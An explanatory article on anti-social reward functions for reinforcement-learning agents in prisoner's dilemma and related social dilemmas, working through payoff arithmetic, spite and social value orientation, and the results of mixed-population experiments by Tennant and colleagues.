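# Anti-social learning agents in mixed populations and their effect on cooperation

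## Social dilemmas, learning agents and anti-social aims

An anti-social learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error from a reward that rises when others do worse, when payoffs become more unequal, or when the agent defects (does not cooperate), regardless of its own payoff. Researchers place such agents in simulated populations with cooperative and self-interested learners and measure how much cooperation survives. The setting is usually a social dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse when everyone defects.

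The oldest research behind the subject is on spite, which in biology and economics means harming another at a loss to oneself, and on how such behaviour can persist. Researchers in algorithmic game theory, the branch of computer science that studies strategic users of networks and other shared systems, later added malicious players, who want to damage the system, to models that had assumed only selfish ones. The newest research is on moral reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn side by side. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) turned utilitarianism, duty ethics and virtue ethics into reward signals in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), they added four anti-social counterparts and let all the types learn in mixed populations.

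### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs from the 2024 study, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cares only about its own points therefore defects in either case, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing just its own move.

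With these payoffs, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains one point and lowers the partner's payoff by three, whatever the partner does. Each switch therefore reduces the collective payoff, the sum of the players' payoffs, by two points, from 6 to 4 to 2. Cooperating means giving up one point so that the partner receives three. A defector can withhold those three points, but it cannot destroy points the partner would otherwise have kept.

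*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for defecting alone must exceed the payoff for mutual cooperation, which must exceed the payoff for mutual defection, which must be at least the payoff for cooperating alone. Two cooperators must also earn more in total than a defector and a cooperator, so that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

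When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past moves, which is called reciprocity. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player first defects, then defects for ever after. Steady cooperation earns the player 3 in every round, while defecting earns 4 once and 1 from then on. If the player values each later round at a fraction δ of the one before, cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is at least 1/3. Reputation extends reciprocity to strangers, because a player can respond to how someone has treated others before the two have met. In the 2024 study, each agent sees the latest move of every possible partner before it picks one. This gives an agent a reason to look cooperative, so that others pick it, and a reason to seek out cooperators and exploit them.

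How long reciprocity lasts depends on what the players do after a mistake. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, consider players who remember one round. Only three of such a player's 16 possible strategies can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one. One of these, always-defect, is an equilibrium for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated, so a single accidental defection locks the pair into defection until both accidentally cooperate in the same round. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates after any round in which the two moves matched, so an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection before both cooperate again.

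The public goods game is the standard model for larger groups. Each of *n* players may contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor *r* and shared equally among all players. When *r* is between 1 and *n*, each contribution raises the group's total but returns less to the contributor than they put in, so a self-interested player gives nothing and benefits from what others contribute.

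### How an agent learns from rewards

A learning agent isn't given the payoff table, so it has to discover from experience which moves earn reward. Most work on this subject uses Q-learning, in which the agent stores a number, called a Q-value, for every pair of a state (what it observes before moving) and an action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

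In each round the agent observes its state *s*, for instance the partner's previous move. It picks an action *a*, normally the one with the highest Q-value in that state. It then receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new state *s′*, and corrects the number it has just relied on:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The discount factor γ has the same role as δ above, and "max" selects the highest Q-value available in the new state.

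In this example, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.90, as in the 2023 study. The partner cooperated last time, and in that state the agent's Q-values are 5 for cooperation and 6 for defection. The agent defects, the partner cooperates again, and the agent earns 4. The state is unchanged and its highest Q-value is 6, so the target for the update is 4 + 0.90 × 6 = 9.4, which is 3.4 above the current Q-value for defection. The agent adds one hundredth of that difference, raising the Q-value from 6 to 6.034. Its Q-value for cooperation stays at 5 because it did not cooperate.

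An agent can respond only to the information in its state, and the number of possible states grows fast as that information increases. When each of 16 agents chooses a partner based on the other 15 agents' last moves, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible states. In that study, Tennant and colleagues therefore used a small neural network to estimate the Q-values instead of storing them in a table.

An agent that always took the action that currently looks best might never find a better one, so learning agents also explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent moves at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best-looking action. Some experimenters let ε shrink to zero, as in the 2023 study, where it fell steadily from 1. In the 2024 study, ε stayed at 0.05 for the game and 0.1 for the choice of partner. Half of the random moves in that game are cooperative, so even an agent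 that has settled on defection cooperates in about one round in forty.

In the 2023 study, which used slightly different payoffs (2 each for mutual defection and 1 for a lone cooperator), Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times for 10,000 rounds. The self-interested Q-learner ended up defecting against every kind of partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Players in that game have two motives to defect, greed towards a cooperator and fear of a defector. In a game that kept the greed but removed the fear, two self-interested learners ended up cooperating with each other in 21% of runs.

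Repeating the game does little on its own to make such learners cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer studied pairs that never stop exploring and so never settle permanently, and measured the share of time each pair spent in cooperative strategies. They derived a threshold for the discount factor above which win-stay, lose-shift should withstand random moves better than constant defection does. The threshold is a rule of thumb, but it sorted cooperative from uncooperative settings well in their simulations, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the payoffs in the table above (4, 3, 1 and 0), the threshold is exactly 1 without exploration and higher with it. Since a discount factor must be below 1, the rule predicts mostly defection however much the two learners value the future, even though a player who understood the game could have reason to cooperate from δ = 1/3.

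### The moving target

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best behaviour if the environment stays the same, but the environment changes when other agents are also learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes this difficulty, known as the moving target problem. The same action in the same state can bring different rewards at different times because the other agents have changed their behaviour in between. The problem gets worse the less the agents know about one another's behaviour.

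According to *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), a Q-value takes on average about 1/α updates to approach a new true value, or about 100 updates at α = 0.01. Because an agent updates only the Q-value of the action it takes, one that rarely cooperates may need thousands of rounds to collect 100 new observations of the payoff from cooperating.

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) paired two Q-learners with no memory of past moves in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one run, the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. About two million steps later the cooperation collapsed, and the pair eventually fell into a permanent oscillation. The cause was outdated value estimates. While one agent mostly defects, its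 estimate of the value of cooperating lags behind the true value. When the estimate catches up, the agent begins to cooperate, which makes defection more profitable for its partner, and the two swap roles. With the exploration setting used in that run, the oscillation appeared only at discount factors above roughly 0.75.

These were two identical learners in one small game, and the timings will not carry over to other set-ups. The result is still a reason to be careful with cooperation rates measured at the end of a run, since a long stable stretch need not be the final state. Anti-social learners change their behaviour as they learn, like any other learners, so their partners face a harder learning problem than they would with a fixed defector, which always defects and never learns.

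### Selfish, pro-social and anti-social aims

The update rule does not require *r* to be the game payoff. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took from psychology the idea of behaviour done for its own sake and used it to help artificial agents build reusable skills. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later article with the same main title, stress that rewards are abstract signals whose source and meaning are irrelevant to the algorithm, and find no sharp computational line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Work on social dilemmas uses the terms more simply. The extrinsic reward is the game payoff, and an intrinsic reward is any other signal the designer computes and gives to the agent.

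A selfish agent learns from its own game payoff and is indifferent to everyone else's. A utilitarian agent, which is pro-social, learns from the collective payoff. An anti-utilitarian agent, which is anti-social, learns from the negative of the collective payoff. The same four outcomes then produce these learning signals:

| Outcome | Selfish | Utilitarian | Anti-utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | −6 |
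| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The utilitarian agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The selfish and anti-utilitarian agents do better by defecting, so an observer could not tell them apart in a single round. A partner who retaliates can hurt the selfish agent, which gets 3 from mutual cooperation but only 1 from mutual defection. Retaliation instead helps the anti-utilitarian agent, because mutual defection is its best outcome in the game.

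Some designs mix the two kinds of reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrow an idea from social psychology, that people transform a game's payoffs (the "given matrix") into an "effective matrix" that reflects how they value the outcomes. Each of their agents receives its game payoff minus a penalty that grows as the split between its own reward and the group's moves away from the split it prefers. The experiments covered preferences from purely individualistic to purely altruistic, but not competitive or harmful ones. In this literature, altruism means that an agent's utility rises with another's payoff, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) defines it. An anti-social agent's utility falls as the other's payoff rises.

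The moral agents of Tennant and colleagues learn from the intrinsic reward alone. An agent that learns from a mix of intrinsic reward and its own payoff still loses something when that payoff falls. An anti-utilitarian agent has no separate interest in its own payoff, so a fine that lowers that payoff and benefits nobody else would increase its reward.

### Three ways a population changes

In the experiments with moral rewards, each agent learns by changing only its behaviour. Its reward function stays fixed, so a population that begins with eight anti-utilitarian agents also ends with eight.

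In much of the older theory, individuals copy successful others. A player compares its payoff with a neighbour's and adopts the neighbour's strategy with a probability that increases with the neighbour's payoff advantage. This assumes that players can see what others earn, which Zheng and colleagues say is often unrealistic. They cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices and leaves up to 38% unexplained.

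In biological models, types reproduce. The replicator equation is the standard description for large populations in which anyone may meet anyone. It sets the growth rate of each type's share equal to that type's payoff minus the population average. Suppose half the population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and pairs form at random. Cooperators then receive 1.5 on average and defectors 2.5, and the population average is 2, so the cooperators' share shrinks. It keeps shrinking towards zero because defectors' average payoff is one point higher whatever the mix of the two types.

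When agents learn individually, an anti-social aim persists however badly the agents with that aim do in the game, because the experimenter sets how many of them there are. Under copying or reproduction, the aim spreads only if agents with it earn higher game payoffs than the others. An anti-social type can therefore spread by reducing its rivals' payoffs more than its own.

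## What each anti-social reward tells an agent to do

Tennant and colleagues made their four anti-social rewards by reversing four pro-social ones, as with the utilitarian and anti-utilitarian agents. A deontological agent, modelled on duty ethics, loses points when it defects against a partner who has just cooperated, while its malicious counterpart gains points. The other two pairs come from virtue ethics, one contrasting equality with inequality and the other kindness with aggression.

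If R is the agent's own game payoff in a round and R′ is its partner's, the four anti-social rewards are:

- Anti-utilitarian: −(R + R′).
- Malicious-deontological: ξ if the agent defects and the partner's previous move was cooperation, otherwise 0.
- Inequality-seeking: |R − R′| / (R + R′), which is the gap between the two payoffs as a share of their sum.
- Aggressive: ξ if the agent defects, otherwise 0.

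The constant ξ is 5, slightly more than the highest game payoff. Tennant and colleagues report that smaller values did not affect the overall results. This is expected for agents that learn only from the intrinsic reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour earns most. ξ would matter for an agent that also learned from its game payoff, because it would set how many game points a defection is worth.

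With the payoffs of the 2024 study, the rewards come out as follows.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious-deontological, if the partner cooperated last time | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious-deontological, if the partner defected last time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
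| Inequality-seeking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The anti-utilitarian and inequality-seeking rewards depend on what both players earn, so they change when the game's payoffs change. The malicious-deontological and aggressive rewards depend only on moves, so they stay the same in any game with the same two actions.

Each agent's incentives follow from this table by arithmetic. They are not experimental results, and a learner may be slow to discover them.

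In the 2024 study, differences in the rewards of a single round explain most of what an agent can learn about its own moves. The next state the agent observes is its partner's move in the same round, which its own move cannot have influenced. The immediate reward is therefore almost the only systematic difference between cooperating and defecting when the agent updates its Q-values. In the 2023 study, the state contained both players' last moves, so an agent could learn to connect its own defection with its partner's later retaliation.

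### Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents

Defecting raises an anti-utilitarian agent's reward from −6 to −4 against a cooperator and from −4 to −2 against a defector. This is a gain of 2 in both cases, compared with 1 for a selfish agent.

The agent gains another 2 whenever its partner defects. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, copying the agent's previous move, and the agent defects once and then returns to cooperation. A selfish agent gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, when the partner retaliates, while an anti-utilitarian agent gains 2 in each round. An anti-utilitarian agent that could plan ahead would try to provoke its partner into defecting, as well as defecting itself.

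The aggressive agent gains 5 by defecting, whatever its partner does and whatever the game's payoffs are. Once it has learned this, it behaves like a fixed defector except when it explores.

### Inequality-seeking agents

An inequality-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 when the two moves differ and 0 when they match, so it should defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Cooperating with a defector gives the partner 4 points and the agent none. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns an average reward of *p* and cooperating earns 1 − *p*, so the agent should defect only when *p* is above one half. Among players who mostly defect, this anti-social reward favours cooperation and makes the agent easy to exploit.

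When two inequality-seeking agents play each other, there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one agent cooperates and the other defects. Both earn the full intrinsic reward, although the defector receives 4 game points and the cooperator none.

The pairing of an inequality-seeking agent with an equality-seeking one is less stable. The equality-seeker's reward is 1 minus the inequality-seeker's, so the equality-seeker earns 1 when the moves match. The table gives the inequality-seeker's reward first.

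| | Equality-seeker cooperates | Equality-seeker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-seeker cooperates | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Inequality-seeker defects | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In every cell, one of the two players would gain by switching, so no pair of fixed moves is stable. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability one half. The four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are then equally likely, and each player averages 2 game points per round.

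Learners that use the ε-greedy rule cannot maintain an even mix of actions, because they choose the action that looks best in nearly every round. The two agents are likely to keep switching in response to each other, so their cooperation rate depends on when the experimenter measures it.

### Malicious-deontological agents

A malicious-deontological agent earns 5 by defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, even if the partner defects in the current round. If the partner defected last time, the agent earns 0 whatever it does. It can therefore collect 5 in every round from a partner who always cooperates and nothing from one who always defects.

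This gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to cooperate sometimes. If it always defects against a tit-for-tat partner, the partner soon stops cooperating and the reward falls to zero. If it instead plays the opposite of the partner's last move, the pair enters a cycle in which the agent cooperates for two rounds and defects for two, earning 5 in half of all rounds, or 2.5 per round on average. Unlike the anti-utilitarian agent, which does best when cooperation disappears, this agent needs partners who sometimes cooperate so that it can defect against them.

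The learners in the 2024 study are poorly equipped to find this cycle because the partner's reply comes too late to be included in the update. After a partner defects, both of their possible moves earn 0. Tennant and colleagues attribute this agent's failure to defect all the time in the experiments to partner selection, but the tie may also be part of the reason.

### Spite as a weight on the other player's payoff

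Economists and biologists often describe hostility with a single number. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, uses a formula that Morgan and Steiglitz proposed in 2003. A player's payoff becomes its own payoff minus *b* times the other player's, where *b*, the degree of spite, lies between 0 and 1. For the payoffs of the 2024 study this gives:

| Outcome | Spiteful payoff |
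|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 − 3b |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −4b |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 − b |

The gain from defecting is 4 − (3 − 3b) against a cooperator and (1 − b) + 4b against a defector. Both equal 1 + 3b. A selfish player, with b = 0, gains 1, and a fully spiteful player, with b = 1, gains 4. Spite strengthens the existing incentive to defect. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma for any b below 1.

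It does make cooperation harder to sustain through reciprocity. For a selfish player, mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection. For a spiteful one the advantage is only 2 − 2b, so the threat of retaliation carries less weight. Against a partner who answers a first defection by defecting for ever, steady cooperation is now worthwhile only when

δ ≥ (1 + 3b) / (3 + b),

where δ is again the value a player places on later rounds. The threshold rises from the selfish player's 1/3 to about 0.71 when *b* is one half, and to 1 when *b* is 1. At that point the players' interests are completely opposed and no amount of patience is enough.

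Other anti-social aims reduce or reverse the weight on the agent's own payoff. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) defines a spiteful bidder as one that maximises a weighted difference between its own profit and its competitors' profits. When the weight on its own profit is zero, the bidder is a malicious player that aims only to minimise its competitors' profits, such as a jammer in a network.

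In the 2024 prisoner's dilemma, switching to defection raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. If the agent's reward gives weight *u* to its own payoff and *v* to its partner's, defecting therefore changes that reward by *u* − 3*v*. The reward changes by −2(*u* + *v*) when both players switch from cooperation to defection.

| Aim | Own weight *u* | Partner's weight *v* | Gain from defecting | Gain when both switch to defection |
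|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Spiteful, b = ½ | 1 | −½ | 2.5 | −1 |
| Spiteful, b = 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The anti-utilitarian agent has a smaller incentive to defect than the fully spiteful one, because it counts its own extra point as a loss. It also gains the most when cooperation breaks down. Retaliation can discourage a spiteful agent as long as *b* is below 1, but it rewards a malicious or anti-utilitarian one.

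A much weaker kind of spite acts only as a tie-breaker. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) considers bidders who maximise their own payoff first and hurt others only when doing so doesn't lower that payoff. Such a bidder might raise the price a rival pays without affecting what it wins itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two moves never give an agent equal payoffs, so this kind of spite would not change a selfish agent's behaviour.

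*Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) describes an aim close to the anti-utilitarian one. Its adversary stands outside the game, and its payoff is the shortfall between what two players would earn by cooperating and what they actually earn. With the 2024 payoffs, the shortfall is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 4 when both do. These values are the anti-utilitarian rewards plus 6, so the two aims rank the outcomes identically. Unlike the inequality-seeking aim, neither depends on how the players divide the total.

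Hirota's adversary is rewarded once, when it makes cooperation collapse, so it may wait until a collapse would do more harm. Suppose the players would lose 4 points if cooperation collapsed now and 10 if it collapsed in the next period, and the adversary values a point in the next period at 0.9 of a point now. Waiting is then worth 9 to the adversary, compared with 4 for acting now. If it must give up points to keep the opportunity open, waiting is still better as long as it gives up fewer than 5. An anti-utilitarian learner has no comparable reason to protect cooperation, because it is rewarded every round and cooperation lowers that reward each time.

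### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe preferences over one's own and others' outcomes with an angle, which they call social value orientation. On a graph, the horizontal axis is the agent's own payoff and the vertical axis is the average payoff of the others. An angle θ gives the agent's own payoff the weight cos θ and the others' average the weight sin θ:

reward = R cos θ + R′ sin θ.

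At 0° the agent is selfish, and at 45° it values its own and others' payoffs equally. Below 0° it gains when others lose. Between 0° and −90°, the spite weight *b* is the absolute value of the angle's tangent, so a fully spiteful agent (*b* = 1) is at −45°.

*Role Play* (Long, Wen and colleagues, 2024) names eight points on the circle. The last column gives the gain from defecting in the 2024 prisoner's dilemma, cos θ − 3 sin θ.

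| Angle | Name | Reward rises with | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135° | Martyr | Lower own payoff, higher payoff for others | −2.83 |
| 90° | Altruistic | Higher payoff for others | −3 |
| 45° | Prosocial | Higher payoff for both | −1.41 |
| 0° | Individualistic | Higher own payoff | 1 |
| −45° | Competitive | Higher own payoff, lower payoff for others | 2.83 |
| −90° | Sadistic | Lower payoff for others | 3 |
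| −135° | Sadomasochistic | Lower payoff for both | 1.41 |
| −180° | Masochistic | Lower own payoff | −1 |

The anti-utilitarian agent is at −135°. The figure of 1.41 is its earlier gain of 2 divided by √2, because the formula scales the two weights differently. Long and colleagues' label fits, since this agent gains from its own losses as well as its partner's. The other three anti-social agents cannot be placed on the circle. The aggressive and malicious-deontological rewards ignore payoffs, and the inequality-seeking reward counts a payoff gap in either direction, whereas the competitive agent is rewarded for being ahead.

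In this game, defecting gives an agent more reward than cooperating once its angle falls below about 18°, where it gives its partner's payoff less than a third of the weight it gives its own. Beyond about −162°, the agent is rewarded enough for losing that cooperating becomes the better choice again. Just above −45°, a partner can deter the agent from defecting by threatening to retaliate, because mutual cooperation is still worth more to the agent than mutual defection, but below −45° mutual defection is worth more.

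Researchers use these names inconsistently. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies "competitive" to the whole range from −90° to 0°, so it calls Long and colleagues' sadistic agent "purely competitive". *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) uses cut-offs from human psychology, which class anyone below −12.04° as competitive. At that angle an agent subtracts only about a fifth of the others' average payoff from its own, while the fully spiteful agent at −45° subtracts all of it.

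The penalty that McKee and colleagues subtract from an agent's game payoff uses the angle differently. They first calculate the observed angle, which is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent then receives

U = R − w · |target angle − observed angle|,

where *w* sets how much the deviation counts. Their individualistic-to-altruistic range corresponds to target angles from 0° to 90°, which they chose as the closest match to earlier research on agents that share rewards. They noted that the rest of the circle contains interesting preferences too.

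Extending this penalty formula to hostile aims would cause two problems. The angle depends on how players split a reward, not on the reward's size, so payoffs of 3 each and 1 each both give 45°. The penalty therefore cannot express an anti-utilitarian preference for mutual defection over mutual cooperation. Also, in a game without negative payoffs, the observed angle never falls below 0°, so an agent with a target of −45° could never reach it. The weighted sum with cosine and sine avoids both problems. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) calls this sum the vector-projection approach and contrasts it with the earlier penalty.

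The choice of range also affected what the 2020 experiments could show. In both games, five agents collect apples in a grid world and can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Selfish agents fired often at first and then learned to stop. Each hit lowers the average reward of the other four agents by 12.5. Ignoring retaliation, an agent that subtracted *b* times that average from its own reward would gain from firing whenever *b* exceeded 0.08, a slight degree of hostility that corresponds to an angle of about −5°.

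### How the game hides or reveals hostility

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent loses no game points by harming its partner, so a hostile agent and a selfish one make the same move. In other games, the two motives lead to different moves.

The 2023 study by Tennant and colleagues included two of them. In the volunteer's dilemma, also known as chicken, someone has to take on a burden, and the worst outcome for both players is that nobody does. In the stag hunt, two players can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone, so cooperation is best for both but risky. The payoffs were:

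| Outcome (agent's payoff, partner's payoff) | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The next table shows the effects of an agent switching from cooperation to defection. The first two numeric columns give changes in game payoffs, and the last three give changes in the agent's reward under different aims.

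| Game and partner's move | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Selfish gain | Anti-utilitarian gain | Spiteful gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, either move | +1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2b |
| Volunteer's dilemma, partner cooperates | +1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2b |
| Volunteer's dilemma, partner defects | −1 | −4 | −1 | 5 | −1 + 4b |
| Stag hunt, partner cooperates | −1 | −4 | −1 | 5 | −1 + 4b |
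| Stag hunt, partner defects | +1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2b |

The anti-utilitarian agent gains by defecting in every row. The selfish agent should cooperate when its partner defects in the volunteer's dilemma and when its partner cooperates in the stag hunt. Defecting in either situation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and its partner's by 4, which is spite in the biologists' sense. The anti-utilitarian agent's incentive to defect is five times as large in these two situations as in the other rows. A spiteful agent defects in them only when *b* exceeds one quarter, so a mildly spiteful agent acts like a selfish one even in these games.

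The inequality-seeking agent earns more when its move differs from its partner's, by 3/7 in the volunteer's dilemma and 3/5 in the stag hunt. In the volunteer's dilemma, a selfish agent also does best by playing the opposite of its partner's move, so the two agents behave the same way. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent does best by matching its partner, so the two agents choose different moves whatever the partner does.

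The 2023 experiments included no anti-social agents, so these predictions still need testing. In those experiments, selfish learners reached mutual cooperation with utilitarian, deontological and kind partners in more than 40% of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and more than 55% in the stag hunt.

In the stag hunt, a selfish agent earns 5 by cooperating with a partner who reliably cooperates and 4 by defecting. Selfish learners still ended up defecting against cooperative partners, which never exploited anyone in this game, in as many as 43% of runs. Defection in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a hostile aim, even when it lowers the agent's own reward. An observer would need to compare defection rates over many runs, and an anti-utilitarian agent that had learned its incentives should defect in nearly all of them.

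### Agents trained with hostile orientations

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) extended the tests below 0° in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained four agents, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, on versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. Agents moved around a map collecting cooperative and defecting resources, and their payoffs in each encounter depended on the mixture they carried. Each agent's reward was the sum weighted by the cosine and sine of its angle. In all three games, agents with larger angles behaved more altruistically.

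An angle of −15° is mildly hostile, corresponding to a spite weight *b* of about 0.27. The payoffs in these games differed from those in the 2023 study by Tennant and colleagues. With these payoffs, a spiteful agent should refuse to give way to a defector in chicken only when *b* exceeds 0.4, and should abandon a reliable cooperator in the stag hunt only when *b* exceeds 0.5. The agent at −15° therefore had the same best response as a selfish agent to any partner who always cooperated or always defected.

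Its orientation could still affect what it did when it was unsure what its partner would do. In this stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 2 whatever the partner does. A selfish agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. For a spiteful agent the threshold rises to 0.5/(1 − b), which is about 68% for mild spite at −15°.

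Madhushani and colleagues also trained five agents, the same four angles plus 90°, in a game with an openly harmful action. Players eat mushrooms of four colours:

- A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player who eats it.
- A green one gives 2/5 of a point in total, shared among all players.
- A blue one gives 3/4 of a point in total, shared among everyone except the eater.
- An orange one costs the eater 0.1 points and destroys each red mushroom on the map with a probability of 25%.

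Eating an orange mushroom also freezes the player for 15 steps, so a selfish player has no direct reason to eat one. Averaged over three training runs, agents with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and some orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue ones. Because Madhushani and colleagues describe "low (or negative)" angles together, we can't separate the effect of the one hostile agent, and the selfish agent may have eaten some of the orange mushrooms because it had learned imperfectly.

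Later designs also include hostile orientations. Long and colleagues use the full circle to define roles for a single neural network, which receives its role as an input and estimates those of the other players. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, language-model players received angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60° in Port of Mars, a game in which players balance their own points against the health of a shared system. The player at −15° averaged 10 points and the player at 60° averaged 4. Players at low angles behaved like competitive maximisers of their own points, so a mildly hostile agent is again hard to distinguish from a selfish one.

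## Nine mixed populations of learning agents

Tennant and colleagues first released their experiment with the four anti-social rewards in March 2024. They published the conference version in October 2024 and last revised the paper in February 2026.

### How the experiment works

There are nine types of agent: one selfish, four pro-social and four anti-social. There are also nine populations, one for each type. Each has eight agents of that type and one of each other type, 16 in total. Tennant and colleagues call the largest group the majority, although it is exactly half the population.

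Training runs in episodes, and every episode has the same steps:

- Each agent looks at the latest moves of the other 15 and picks one of them as a partner.
- Each of the 16 resulting pairs plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Before moving, both players see only each other's latest move.
- All agents update their networks at the same time.

In each episode, an agent plays one game with the partner it picked and one more with each agent that picked it. Agents therefore play two games per episode on average, but an agent that no other agent picks plays only one, and an agent that every other agent picks plays 16. These differences affect several of the results.

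Each run lasts 30,000 episodes, or 480,000 games, and there are 20 runs for each population. The exploration rates stay at 10% for choosing a partner and 5% for choosing a move.

Every agent has two Q-networks, one for picking partners and one for playing, each with a single hidden layer of 256 units. Both learn from the same reward. The partner network learns only from the game the agent itself arranged, while the playing network learns from every game the agent took part in. The discount factor is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.001. Agents discard their records after each episode, so they learn from the most recent games.

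The partner network can tell individuals apart because each agent keeps the same place in the list of moves. The playing network receives only the partner's last move, not the partner's identity. An agent can therefore learn to seek out a particular individual, but it has to play the same way against everyone who made the same last move.

### How much the populations cooperated

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or a kind majority, where about 70% of players were cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority, the figure was about 60%. It was about the same with an equality-seeking majority as with an inequality-seeking one, below 60% in both cases. The population with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated least.

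The populations reached these levels in different ways. With a kind majority, cooperation rose early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, soon recovered to 70% and was stable from about episode 13,000. With a utilitarian majority, it stayed around 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and settled at the higher level at about the same time as in the kind-majority population. With a deontological majority, it dropped within the first 1,000 episodes and then stayed at 60%.

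### What the mix of types explains

Much of this follows from how many agents of each type there are. A population with a utilitarian majority contains eight utilitarian agents and one each of the deontological, equality-seeking and kind types. So 11 of its 16 agents, or 69%, are pro-social, which is close to the observed cooperation rate of 70%. If every pro-social agent cooperated and every other agent defected, this composition effect would produce a cooperation rate of 69% without any agent influencing another.

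The simple count fails for the equality-seeking majority, which also has 11 pro-social agents but cooperates much less. Equality-seekers are content with mutual defection, so they are not reliable cooperators. It is better to group the types by what they do. Tennant and colleagues found that most types behaved in much the same way in every population:

- Utilitarian, deontological and kind agents settled on cooperation.
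- Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents settled on defection, and selfish agents mostly did too.
- Equality-seeking and inequality-seeking agents varied from one population to another, and malicious-deontological agents never defected all the time.

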